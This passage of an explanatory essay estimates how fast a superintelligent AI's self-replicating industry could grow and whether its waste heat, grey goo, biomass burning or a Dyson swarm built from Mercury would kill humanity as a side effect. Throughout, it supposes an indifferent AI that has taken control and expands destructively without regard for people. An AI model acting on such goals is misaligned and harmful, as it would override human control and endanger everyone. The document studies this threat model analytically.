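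The other estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its own price. A basic calculation gives five months if the robot worked as well as a productive manual worker. Forethought lengthens this to one or two years to allow for complications, then shortens it to about a year because AI would replace the human planning that goes into building robots. Its overall conclusion varies, favouring about a year in one place and a few years in another.

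Forethought then expects growth to speed up, because industries usually get better at making things as they make more of them. It estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled, with a middle estimate of three. Suppose the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and so on. Thirty doublings, enough to turn one robot into a billion, would then take about six years instead of thirty.

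Forethought assumes that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 10¹⁴ humanoid robots at 100 watts each, about a billion times as many as existed in 2025. By the time there were that many, the robot population would double every few hours under its middle estimate and in less than a second under its most aggressive one. No factory could build a robot that fast, so the calculation mainly shows that past learning rates can't continue over such a large increase. Forethought instead suggests days or weeks as the shortest plausible doubling time, based on biology, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

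Rats and flies are a weaker comparison than they seem because, somewhat like von Neumann's machine, they live among ready-made parts. A rat can't make several of the amino acids and vitamins it needs, so it gets them from food made by other organisms. A robot economy has to make silicon chips from sand and steel from ore. Plants are a better comparison, since they build themselves from air, water, sunlight and a few minerals. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, can double in about two days. This shows that fast replication from raw materials is possible, but not that robots could build industrial equipment such as power stations as quickly.

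The estimate from factories counts only manufacturers' capital, which leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that supply them. If these had to grow as well and were worth as much as the factories, the doubling time would be four years instead of two. Much of what factories produce is also food, clothes and medicine, and the plants that make these can't simply switch to making machine tools. Forethought warns that one kind of equipment that improves slowly could hold back everything else. It also lists resource shortages as a possible bottleneck, though it doubts they would stop growth, and notes that people might choose not to automate everything, which would matter little after an AI takeover.

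Robots have helped to build robots for decades. Freitas and Zachary report that in 1980 Japan's Fujitsu FANUC planned a factory where robots would make robots with only 100 supervisory staff. The company expected to raise annual output from $70 million to $300 million in five years and employ 200 people. Yet the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, according to Forethought. People still do most of the mining, construction, repair and design behind those robots, and companies buy only as many robots as they can use. As of October 2026, nobody has publicly demonstrated an industrial system that mines its own materials, makes every part and builds a working copy of itself without people.

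The evidence therefore supports a doubling time of one to several years more strongly than one of days or weeks. The slower rate may still be enough to cause extinction as a side effect. An industry that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in 20 years and a millionfold in 40. People could die from the effects of that growth on Earth long before the industry's energy use approached the Sun's output.

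### Grey goo

Much smaller machines could in theory multiply much faster. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler worried about replicators such as artificial plants with leaves as efficient as solar cells, and tough artificial bacteria that ate anything. The bacteria might spread on the wind and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Writers on nanotechnology call this the grey goo problem.

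In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) estimated that the simplest replicator would need about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If each new component started working as soon as it was made, a single replicator could turn the biosphere into more replicators in about two hours. The total mass of replicators would increase about 10³³ times, or roughly 110 doublings.

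The replicators would first have to reach the material they consume. If the wind carried them from one place at ten metres a second, they would take about a month to spread around the world. Releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites could reduce this to 40 minutes. They would also need the right elements. Sulphur makes up about 4 to 8 per cent of the designs Freitas considered, but only 0.2 per cent of a human body and less of the Earth's crust. The shortage of sulphur might make replication 19 to 41 times slower, although a better design could use less of it.

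Energy and heat would limit how fast replicators could convert living matter. Freitas assumes that rebuilding this matter takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram, while the matter supplies only about 10. The replicators would need another source of energy, such as sunlight, and could not finish in two hours. Nearly all the energy they used would also turn into heat. Freitas calculates that limiting the warming of the Earth to about 4 °C would stretch the process to around 20 months. Working faster would warm the Earth more and make the replicators easier to detect. He concludes that careful monitoring could reveal every scenario he examined in time for people to respond.

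This is reassuring if the danger is a laboratory accident. Freitas also thinks such an accident is very unlikely, because replicators that can digest all living things would take a long, deliberate effort to design. Neither point is much reassurance against a superintelligence, which could make that effort. If it had already taken control, people might detect the heat but be unable to respond.

A stronger reason to doubt grey goo is that an AI would have little use for it. In *Safe exponential manufacturing*, Chris Phoenix and Drexler (2004) argue that manufacturing with molecular precision doesn't need free-living replicators. A "nanofactory" could hold tiny machines in fixed positions, supply them with purified chemicals and power, and send them instructions from outside. It could make parts for another factory without the ability to move around or process natural materials. A free-living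 replicator would have to carry its own instructions, find raw materials and break them down, all of which would use material and energy that could go into production. Phoenix and Drexler consider weapons made with nanotechnology a more serious concern, because they would be easier to build than grey goo and more likely to attract investment.

Their argument is mainly about what human manufacturers should do, but the same economics would apply to an AI. An AI that wanted power stations would probably choose fixed factories over grey goo. It might use free-living replicators as weapons, but then the killing would be deliberate rather than a side effect.

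### Are such machines possible?

Some chemists doubt that machines could build other machines molecule by molecule in the way Drexler proposed. The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a form of carbon. In a 2001 *Scientific American* article, he argued that a machine would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms involved in a reaction, and there wouldn't be room for them. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which atoms would bond to the fingers and could not be released.

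Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold reactive molecules and press them together in the right place, much as enzymes and ribosomes do. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes need water, which limits what they can make, and that they can't build a laser or a steel beam. Drexler said his machines would work without water and guide reactions by positioning the molecules mechanically. They never agreed on whether enough such reactions exist to build useful machines.

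Bacteria are microscopic machines that copy themselves, and some do it in 15 to 20 minutes, so physics allows fast replication at that size. It is uncertain whether dry machines made of diamond-like materials could do the same, or whether they could work faster or on more kinds of material than life can. Drexler's calculations don't show that anyone could build a complete system, but Smalley's objections don't prove it impossible, because he attacked a mechanism that Drexler didn't defend.

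Freitas also considered an "aerovore" that would build itself from the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. Hal Finney (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, thought this questionable because most larger designs at the time also needed heavier elements such as metals. A superintelligence might solve some of these problems, but it would still be limited to reactions that chemistry allows.

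The extinction argument doesn't depend on Drexler being right that microscopic self-replicating machines are possible. Robots the size of people and factories the size of towns would multiply more slowly, but their numbers could still grow exponentially. Without microscopic machines, the AI's construction might take decades instead of years.

### Is the biosphere worth burning?

An AI might also use living things as fuel. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an indifferent AI would have a reason to do this because the energy in the biosphere could speed up its other projects. He recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, but says he hasn't checked the figure for years.

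It's possible to check it from the amount of carbon in living things. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated this in 2018 at about 550 billion tonnes. Dry plant matter is about half carbon and releases nearly 20 megajoules per kilogram when it burns, or about 40 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon. The total is therefore

5.5 × 10¹⁴ kg × 4 × 10⁷ J/kg = 2.2 × 10²² J

Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, or 1.5 × 10²² joules a day. Burning every living thing would release as much energy as Earth receives from the sun in a day and a half. Freitas's older estimate of living carbon is about twice as high, which would raise this to a little over three days.

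The factor of ten that Soares remembered differs from this result, but it is correct for a comparison between biomass on land and a day's sunlight at ground level. Almost all biomass is on land, which covers only 30 per cent of the planet, and only about half of the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere gets to the ground. An average square metre of land holds about 150 megajoules of biomass and receives about 16 megajoules of sunlight a day. Freitas similarly puts the energy in land biomass at about ten times the sunlight of an eight-hour day.

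The larger an AI's industry grows, the less the energy stored in the biosphere would be worth to it. That energy could supply an industry the size of humanity's for 70 years. At 10¹⁶ watts, roughly the power of Forethought's robot population, it would last about 25 days. An AI that had captured the Sun's whole output would collect the same amount in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

An AI with a small industry would find the biosphere more valuable, but it would also have better fuels than biomass. Freitas estimates that the world's coal contains 10 to 20 times as much carbon as his figure for all living things. Coal is also drier than wood and lies in thick seams, while plants are spread across continents. Solar panels would also soon produce more energy than burning a forest. A power station might turn 35 per cent of the heat from burning a square metre of average land biomass into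 electricity. A panel of 20 per cent efficiency on the same ground would match that output in about 16 days and then keep working for years.

Soares answers this kind of comparison by saying that the AI doesn't have to choose. It can use the coal, the sunlight and the biosphere, if each yields more energy than it takes to collect. Burning wood passes that test, since people already run power stations on it. But the machines that cut down a forest could be building solar panels instead, so the energy left over also has to be worth more than whatever else they could have done. In an industry that doubles every year, even a short delay in making new machines means fewer machines later. If the AI wanted the ground for solar panels, though, it would have to clear the forest anyway, and could burn the wood for a little extra energy.

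Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a related objection in a comment on Soares's post. He accepts that energy from the biosphere could speed up development slightly but calls the gain a "rounding error" compared with the time an AI would save by not having to keep Earth habitable. He considers climate damage from rapid industrialisation a more plausible cause of mass death, and an AI could do that damage without using living things as fuel.

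## How much industry would make Earth too hot for people?

In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, one way a superintelligence might kill everyone is by building so much machinery that Earth overheats. The Listener's review describes an AI that "boils the oceans dry by using them for coolant". Business Insider's *Forget woke chatbots* quotes Yudkowsky as saying on the *Hard Fork* podcast that "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense" if AI-run fusion plants and computing centres keep expanding.

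Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI that cared only about data would have reason to act on the physical world, because computing depends on physical equipment. They make this argument on the book's website, under the heading *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, and add that humans never evolved an interest in what lies a hundred metres underground, yet dig giant pit mines because they want metal. Soares told Clearer Thinking that an AI would keep building "even to the exclusion of humans' ability to live on the planet".

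In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano considers the by-products of rapid industry a much greater danger than a Dyson sphere.

### How much warming industry would cause

Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. A power station gives off part of its fuel's energy as heat straight away, and the machines it supplies turn almost all the rest into heat as they run. A more efficient machine does more work with the same energy, but that energy still ends up as heat.

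Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it to space. According to the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a surface radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Greenhouse gases send some of this radiation back, so only a fraction τ escapes. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, set the heat coming in equal to the heat going out:

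(S/4)(1 − A) + Q = τσT⁴

S is the strength of sunlight at Earth's distance from the Sun, 1,360 watts per square metre. Earth intercepts a disc of sunlight, but its surface has four times the area of that disc, so the average over the surface is S/4. A is the fraction of sunlight that Earth reflects, about 0.3, and Q is the heat that industry adds per square metre.

Without industry, Earth absorbs 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts over its whole surface. Humans used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of 2 × 10¹³ watts, or 0.04 watts per square metre. By comparison, the greenhouse gases that people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre.

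Dividing the equation with industry by the same equation without it removes τ and gives the warming:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + x)^¼ − 1]

T₀ is today's average surface temperature, 288 K, and x is industrial heat as a fraction of the sunlight Earth absorbs. If x is 0.1, the warming is 6.9 °C. Using 255 K for T₀, the temperature Earth appears to have from space, gives about 6 °C.

| Industrial heat (watts) | Multiple of today's energy use | Doublings from today | Warming before feedbacks |
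|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 × 10¹³ | 1 | 0 | 0.01 °C |
| 2 × 10¹⁵ | 100 | 6.6 | 1.2 °C |
| 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 600 | 9.2 | 6.9 °C |
| 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1,100 | 10.1 | 12 °C |
| 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 6,000 | 12.6 | 54 °C |

At the 2 per cent annual growth typical of the industrial era, energy use would take about 320 years to reach the level in the third row. An AI that took over the world's existing industry and doubled it every year would reach that level in just over nine years.

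Balbi and Lingam compared the formula with a detailed climate simulation of industrial regions in 2100. The formula gave 0.36 °C of warming and the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. The formula probably falls further short at higher temperatures, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that doubling carbon dioxide traps about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms Earth by about 3 °C. At that rate, industrial heat equal to 10 per cent of absorbed sunlight would cause about 18 °C of warming, compared with 7 °C from the formula. This is a rough extrapolation from much smaller changes, but it would mean that Earth reaches each temperature in the table one or two doublings of industrial heat earlier.

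The oceans would delay the warming only briefly. Warming their top 70 metres, which wind keeps well mixed, takes about 10²³ joules per degree. Industry giving off 1.2 × 10¹⁶ watts would release nearly four times that much heat in a year.

### When would people die?

People cool themselves mainly by sweating, which works less well in humid air. Scientists measure the combined effect of heat and humidity with the wet-bulb temperature, the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth with air blowing over it. Human skin is about 35 °C, so above a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C a person can't lose heat even by sweating in front of a fan. In *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber (2010) argued that a few hours of this would kill anyone. They calculated that some places would start to reach the limit after about 7 °C of global warming, and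 that the places where most people live would reach it after 11 or 12 °C.

Later work suggests the limit is lower. Daniel Vecellio and colleagues (2022) had healthy young volunteers do light activity in a heated chamber. Their body temperatures began to climb steadily at wet-bulb temperatures of 30 to 31 °C in humid air, and at 25 to 28 °C in hotter, drier air. At that point the body has lost control of its temperature, which happens some time before death. Jennifer Vanos and colleagues (2023) modelled survival and got limits of about 26 to 34 °C for young adults and 22 to 34 °C for older ones, depending on humidity and sunshine.

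Damage to other species could threaten people before the heat itself does. Balbi and Lingam cite modelling in which rapid warming of about 6 °C is enough to collapse ecosystems worldwide, because species that could stand the heat die out when the species they depend on disappear. Human food supplies could fail in a similar way.

Even so, 12 °C of warming would not kill everyone directly. The interior of Antarctica averages around −50 °C, and people with enough food and power could live there or in cooled shelters elsewhere. Temperatures would have to keep rising for heat to cause extinction.

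One way industry might make Earth too hot for people is by triggering a runaway greenhouse effect. On a hot, wet planet, water vapour blocks radiation from the surface, so only the upper air can radiate to space, and the planet can't lose heat any faster by getting hotter. In *Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates*, Colin Goldblatt and colleagues (2013) put the maximum rate of heat loss at 282 watts per square metre. If Earth took in more than that, it would keep warming until the oceans had evaporated.

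Earth now absorbs 238 watts per square metre, which is 44 below the limit of 282. Over the whole planet, that margin is 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, and industry would use it up after about ten doublings. The real margin is probably larger, because the limit assumes air saturated with water vapour, and the dry air over deserts lets more heat escape. But the table's last row is far past the limit, so its figure of 54 °C is probably much too low. At that level, there might be no stable temperature at which Earth still had oceans.

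Balbi and Lingam use a milder threshold, the "moist greenhouse", in which a planet gradually loses its water to space. Studies estimate that this happens at a surface temperature of about 330 K, or 42 °C hotter than today. By their formula, industrial heat would have to equal 72 per cent of absorbed sunlight to warm Earth that much. They think the formula underestimates warming, and Goldblatt's limit suggests that much less heat would be enough.

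They conclude that if energy use grows by 1 per cent a year, a planet like Earth becomes uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years of the start of its industrial growth. I checked their figures with a formula and got about 960 years from 1800 to reach the 6 °C threshold, and somewhat longer to reach the moist greenhouse.

 Using less energy for the same work would gain little time, since even a tenfold saving lasts for only 3.3 doublings.

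Their estimate of how far such a civilisation could climb the Kardashev scale looks less reliable. They put the ceiling at about 0.85 to 0.9, on a version of the scale where 0.9 means 10¹⁵ watts. By their own formula, that much heat would warm Earth by only 0.6 °C, far too little to remove its water. The limits they start from seem to imply a ceiling slightly above 1.

If industry released 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of heat, it would be past the runaway limit, and Earth would gain roughly 10¹⁷ watts more than it could radiate. This would warm the top 500 metres of the ocean by about 4 °C a year, so even the polar regions would probably be too hot for people within a decade or two. An industry that doubled every year would reach this level three or four years after making the tropics unliveable.

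### What it would take to boil the oceans

The oceans contain about 1.37 × 10²¹ kilograms of water at an average temperature of around 4 °C. Heating a kilogram of seawater to 100 °C takes about 0.38 million joules, and turning it into steam takes another 2.26 million. The total is therefore

1.37 × 10²¹ kg × 2.64 × 10⁶ J/kg = 3.6 × 10²⁷ J

This figure is only rough, because the steam would raise the air pressure and change the boiling point. If no heat escaped, humanity's present energy use would take 5.7 million years to supply that much energy. Industry giving off 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts would take 950 years, industry giving off 10¹⁸ watts would take 114 years, and the Sun's whole output would take nine seconds.

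In practice, heat escapes to space, so industry below the runaway limit would never boil the oceans. To boil them within a century, an AI would need more than 50,000 times humanity's energy use, or about 16 doublings. People would die several doublings earlier, so industry could cause extinction without boiling the oceans.

An AI with fusion reactors would have enough fuel to make Earth too hot for people. Seawater contains about 33 grams of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, per tonne. Fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would release about 1.5 × 10³¹ joules, enough to boil them about 4,000 times.

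### Why the source of power matters

Fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise stay in atomic nuclei, so all of it is extra heat. Solar power from space also adds heat if the collectors beam it to Earth, because they capture sunlight that would have missed the planet. Solar panels on the ground use sunlight that already reaches Earth, so they add heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected.

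*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) overstates the safety of solar panels when it calls solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe" for this reason. Balbi and Lingam show that perfect panels would add about 0.3 watts of heat for each watt they supplied. Real panels add more because they turn most of the light they absorb into waste heat. The table compares the heat that different sources would add to Earth. It assumes that nuclear plants turn a third of their heat into electricity, ground stations convert 80 per cent of a beam from space, and solar panels are 20 per cent efficient and reflect 5 per cent of sunlight.

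| Source | Heat added per watt of electricity |
|---|---:|
| Fission or fusion | 3 watts |
| Solar power beamed from space | 1.25 watts |
| Panels on desert that reflects 35 per cent | 1.5 watts |
| Panels on grassland that reflects 20 per cent | 0.75 watts |
| Panels on sea that reflects 6 per cent | 0.05 watts |

Solar panels on the ground pose a different danger because they take up land. An average square metre of land receives about 185 watts of sunlight, so covering all the land on Earth with these panels would produce 5.5 × 10¹⁵ watts. That is about 270 times humanity's energy use, or eight doublings. An AI that relied on solar panels on land would therefore cover every farm before its waste heat became lethal. It could also put panels on the sea, but if it covered the whole planet with panels that absorbed all the light that hit them, Earth would warm by about 27 °C before counting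 climate feedbacks.

### Could other by-products kill people first?

Greenhouse gases could cause dangerous warming while industry was still fairly small. Katarzyna Tokarska and colleagues (2016) used four climate models to simulate burning five trillion tonnes of carbon, a low estimate of the world's total fossil fuels, and found 6.4 to 9.5 °C of warming. This fuel would last about 300 years at today's rate of energy use. An industry using a hundred times as much energy would burn it in about three years, while its waste heat would warm Earth by little more than 1 °C. Christiano's claim about by-products is therefore plausible for an AI that burns fossil fuels. However, the fuel would run out, and some people would probably survive the warming.

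Mining could destroy farmland even faster than solar panels. People now extract about 100 billion tonnes of material a year, including crops and timber. If extraction grew a thousandfold along with energy use, it would be equivalent to removing the top 27 centimetres of all the world's land every year. An AI could reduce the damage by recycling or by digging deep pits in a few places, but it would need a reason to.

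Toxic pollution is harder to assess, because the harm depends on which chemicals an AI used and how far they spread. Acid gases, heavy metals and radioactive waste could ruin water and crops over large areas. To cause extinction, they would also have to reach people who filtered their air and grew food indoors, or persist until those people's supplies ran out.

Loss of oxygen would be much slower. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of it, and burning every living thing would use up only about a thousandth. Rusting iron could remove the rest, but that would take all the iron from 1.5 million years of steel production at today's rate. Even a steel industry a thousand times larger would need 1,500 years to produce that much.

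In 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined deliberate climate change as part of a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explained in Scientific American that he worked with an engineer and a mathematician to consider how an AI might use nuclear war, pathogens or climate change to kill every human. They assessed only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would want to. They concluded that extinction would be very hard to achieve but not impossible. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that they thought climate change an unlikely route and pandemics a bigger threat.

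Vermeer wrote that carbon dioxide would almost certainly leave some places where people could live. He worried more about much stronger greenhouse gases, and thought a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. One is sulphur hexafluoride, an insulator in electrical equipment that traps more than 20,000 times as much heat over a century as the same mass of carbon dioxide. By a rough calculation, 300 million tonnes of it would trap about 6.5 watts per square metre and cause perhaps 5 °C of warming, so killing everyone would probably take considerably more.

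Vermeer also said that none of the study's scenarios could happen by accident. This is reasonable for an AI working secretly within today's economy, but not for one with a thousand times today's industry. Electrical equipment and factories now release about 9,000 tonnes of sulphur hexafluoride a year. If leaks were also a thousand times larger, they would add up to 300 million tonnes in a little over 30 years, without any plan to harm people. By then, the industry's waste heat would be a much bigger problem.

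### Would heat drive the machines into space?

The main objection to the overheating scenario is that heat is bad for machines too. Computers need cooling, and power stations produce less electricity when their surroundings are warmer. An AI that wanted as much computing as possible would have a selfish reason to move its industry into space before it overheated Earth.

Moving industry into space might not take much energy. A rocket the size of SpaceX's Starship burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane, containing about 5 × 10¹³ joules, to lift 100 tonnes. If the cargo were solar equipment that produced 100 watts per kilogram, it would generate that much energy in about two months. Cooling it would be harder, because space has no air or water to carry heat away. Zhu and Zhu point out that orbiting computers using gigawatts of power would need several square kilometres of radiators. They also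 warn that launches heat Earth in the short term, so each space data centre must run long enough to make up for its own launch.

Machines tolerate much more heat than people do, so warming that made most of the inhabited world unliveable might be only a minor problem for an AI. The maximum efficiency of a heat engine is 1 − T_C/T_H, where T_H is the temperature of its heat source and T_C that of its surroundings. For a power station with steam at 600 K, warming the surroundings by 12 °C lowers that maximum from 52 to 50 per cent. Some computers already use cooling water at 45 °C, which would kill a person who stayed in it.

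Even if the AI moved into space and put all its new factories in orbit, it might keep the old ones on Earth running for as long as they were useful. Zhu and Zhu describe an "accelerationist" future in which people let energy use rise to just below the limit that Earth can bear. An indifferent AI would have reason to respect only the higher limit at which heat began to damage its own equipment.

The objection is strongest if industry becomes cheaper in space than on Earth early. To prevent lethal heat, most new construction would have to move off the planet before industry had doubled about nine times, or perhaps seven or eight if feedbacks are strong. An AI would have less than a decade to learn to build in space if its industry doubled every year, or about 40 years if it doubled every five.

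## How would a Dyson swarm be built, and how long would it take?

An AI that moved its industry into space could use far more energy than Earth receives. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of it. One second of the Sun's output could supply humanity for about 600,000 years at today's rate of use. Smith (2021), in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, calculates that perfectly efficient collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun could meet today's demand with an area of 13,500 square kilometres, about the size of Montenegro. A full swarm at the same distance would have about 20 trillion times that area.

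### Why not a solid shell?

In 1960 Dyson imagined spreading Jupiter's mass two or three metres thick over a sphere at twice Earth's distance from the Sun. Many readers pictured a solid shell. The astronomer Wright (2020) recounts that Dyson soon corrected them in a letter, writing that a solid shell or ring was "mechanically impossible" and that he had meant a "loose collection or swarm of objects". In a 1998 interview, Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*, Dyson said that science fiction writers had come up with the rigid version.

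A solid shell has two main problems. The Sun's pull on one side of it exactly cancels the pull on the other, so nothing holds the shell in place, and after a knock from a comet it would drift until it hit the Sun. It would also collapse. An object in orbit stays up because it moves sideways fast enough, but a shell can't orbit at its poles, so it has to resist the Sun's gravity by being stiff. Wright shows that to avoid buckling, its material would need a stiffness of at least

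E ≈ GMρ/d

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, ρ is the material's density and d is the shell's thickness. A shell ten metres thick and as dense as water would need a stiffness of about 10²² pascals, around a billion times that of carbyne, a form of carbon that is the strongest material known.

In a swarm, each collector follows its own orbit, so it needs very little structural strength. It can also start collecting energy as soon as it is in place and help power the construction of the rest.

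### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives the best-known plan for building a swarm. It argues that a civilisation could easily spread to other galaxies, which makes it more puzzling that we see no aliens. The six hours are the time a finished swarm would need to collect enough energy to launch probes to every galaxy they could reach, and building the swarm would take much longer.

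Armstrong and Sandberg propose building the swarm from material taken from Mercury. The table combines masses and escape energies from Harry's *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) with the strength of sunlight at each body's distance from the Sun.

| Source of material | Mass (kg) | Energy to escape its gravity (megajoules per kg) | Sunlight compared with Earth's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
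| Mercury | 3 × 10²³ | 9 | 6.7 |
| Venus | 5 × 10²⁴ | 54 | 1.9 |
| Earth | 6 × 10²⁴ | 63 | 1 |
| Moon | 7 × 10²² | 3 | 1 |
| Mars | 6 × 10²³ | 13 | 0.43 |
| Asteroid belt | 2 × 10²¹ | about 0 | 0.14 |
| Jupiter | 1 × 10²⁷ | 1,800 | 0.04 |

Mercury is about 70 per cent metal, has almost no air to slow a launch and gets the strongest sunlight of any planet. Smith would use Mars instead, because entering orbit around Mercury takes a speed change of 12.6 kilometres a second, compared with 2.8 for Mars. Mercury's surface temperature also ranges from −170 °C to 449 °C. But Smith exaggerates how weak sunlight is on Mars, apparently by confusing its distance from the Sun (1.52 times Earth's) with the length of its year (1.88 of ours). A collector near Mars would still need about 15 times the area of one near Mercury to gather the same power. The difficulty of reaching Mercury matters most if people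 have to keep sending supplies, whereas self-replicating machines might need to make the trip only once.

In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, construction is a loop:

1. Machines on Mercury set up one square kilometre of solar panels.
2. They use the power to mine material and throw it into space with mass drivers, which are long tracks that accelerate cargo with magnets.
3. Factories turn half of the material into solar collectors and put them in orbit around the Sun. This takes five years.
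4. The collectors beam their energy back to Mercury, where it powers more mining.

They assume that a third of the sunlight that hits the collectors reaches Mercury as useful power. A tenth of this power lifts material off the planet, and the rest goes on breaking chemical bonds, refining and waste. A sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun has an area of 4.21 × 10²² square metres, so half of Mercury's mass would give collectors weighing

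(0.5 × 3.3 × 10²³ kg) / (4.21 × 10²² m²) = 3.92 kg/m²

This is equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. The paper describes that as ample, because most of the swarm could be mirrors made of much thinner film on a light frame.

In full sun at Mercury's distance, each square kilometre of the first array receives about 9 gigawatts. A third of that, 3 gigawatts, becomes useful power, and 300 megawatts of it goes into lifting material off Mercury. At 9 megajoules per kilogram, this lifts 33 kilograms a second, or about a million tonnes a year. A year's material makes about 135 square kilometres of new collectors, which are ready five years later and then power the same process. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, and that most of it would disappear in the last four years.

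### Why the equipment matters more than the energy

The energy needed to pull Mercury apart against its own gravity, called its binding energy, is 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. Dividing this by the Sun's output gives

(1.8 × 10³⁰ J) / (3.8 × 10²⁶ W) ≈ 4,700 seconds

or about 80 minutes. Even if only a thirtieth of the sunlight went into lifting material, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, a complete swarm could supply the energy in 40 hours. By contrast, the sunlight that falls on Mercury itself would take more than 300,000 years to supply it, even with perfect efficiency. How long the job takes therefore depends mainly on how fast the AI can build collectors and the machines that make them.

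Going from one square kilometre of panels to a full swarm takes about 55 doublings. The swarm doubles faster than once per five-year cycle in the plan, because each collector supplies the energy to build many others. People sometimes describe the cycle as a five-year doubling time, but at that rate the full swarm would take more than 270 years to build.

| Doubling time | Time to grow from 1 km² to a full swarm |
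|---|---:|
| Five years | 276 years |
| One year | 55 years |
| 6.8 months (the average implied by Armstrong and Sandberg's total) | 31 years |
| One month | 4.6 years |

Turning rock into working collectors faster would also greatly shorten construction. If this step took one year instead of five, the whole swarm would take roughly ten years under Armstrong and Sandberg's other assumptions.

Their assumptions imply that a collector would take less than three days to generate as much energy as was used to make it. Solar panels on Earth take roughly a year, but a collector at Mercury's distance would receive about 50 times as much sunlight as an average panel on the ground, because sunlight is stronger there and the Sun never sets. An ordinary panel would take only about a week there.

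The plan is much more optimistic about machinery, because it assumes that mines, launchers and factories always grow fast enough to use the available energy. In the last four years they would have to handle most of a planet, at nearly a billion times the rate at which people now extract materials from Earth. The evidence about self-replicating industry supports a doubling time of one to several years better than one of a few months. At that slower pace, construction would take roughly 50 to 300 years in total.

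Without self-replication, construction would be far slower. Smith describes a swarm of 5.5 billion satellites, built on Mars with the help of people and shipments from Earth. After fifty years it would supply only about as much power as humanity used in 2019.

### Could Mercury get rid of the heat?

Like Earth, Mercury can lose heat only by radiating it to space. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a critique of Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, uses the Stefan-Boltzmann law to work out how hot the beamed energy would make the planet. If a finished swarm sent the Sun's whole output to Mercury and all of it became heat, the surface temperature would be

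T = [(3.8 × 10²⁶ W) / (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 7.4 × 10¹³ m²)]^¼ ≈ 97,000 K

The figure 7.4 × 10¹³ is Mercury's surface area. No machine could work near this temperature, because even tantalum hafnium carbide, one of the most heat-resistant materials known, melts at around 4,000 K.

The AI could send less power, but the work would take longer. The table shows how long supplying Mercury's binding energy would take without making the surface hotter than a given temperature. One column assumes, as the critique does, that half of the power lifts material and half becomes heat. The other uses Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of a tenth for lifting and treats the rest as heat.

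| Maximum surface temperature | Heat Mercury can radiate (watts) | Time if half the power lifts material | Time if a tenth does |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 K (red hot) | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 13,000 years | 120,000 years |
| 2,000 K (rock and iron melt) | 6.8 × 10¹⁹ | 840 years | 7,600 years |
| 3,000 K (they begin to boil) | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 4,000 K (almost nothing stays solid) | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 53 years | 470 years |

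These times assume that Mercury keeps its present surface area. If it stayed round as it shrank, they would be about two-thirds longer.

The AI couldn't avoid the problem by storing the heat inside Mercury. At full power, the planet would warm by about 2 °C a second even if the heat spread evenly, which it wouldn't, because heat travels only about 25 metres into rock in a decade.

The heat objection is sound and rules out removing the whole planet in 31 years by this method, but it does much less to rule out a dangerous swarm. By the critique's estimate, heat would start to limit the work after about two decades, when the AI would already have an enormous industry. Growth would then be linear instead of exponential. But even if the surface stayed at 1,000 K and only a tenth of the power went into lifting, the material lifted each year would be enough to build collectors that gathered about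 100 million times as much power as humanity uses.

Another objection, raised in an online discussion of the plan, is that focused sunlight can't make anything hotter than the Sun's surface. This is true, and it would limit the power that mirrors could shine directly on Mercury to about 5 × 10²¹ watts. But Sandberg replied that he and Armstrong had assumed the collectors would turn sunlight into electricity or microwaves before sending it to Mercury. This can concentrate the power further without breaking the laws of thermodynamics, because the collectors give off waste heat elsewhere.

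### Lighter collectors and smaller worlds

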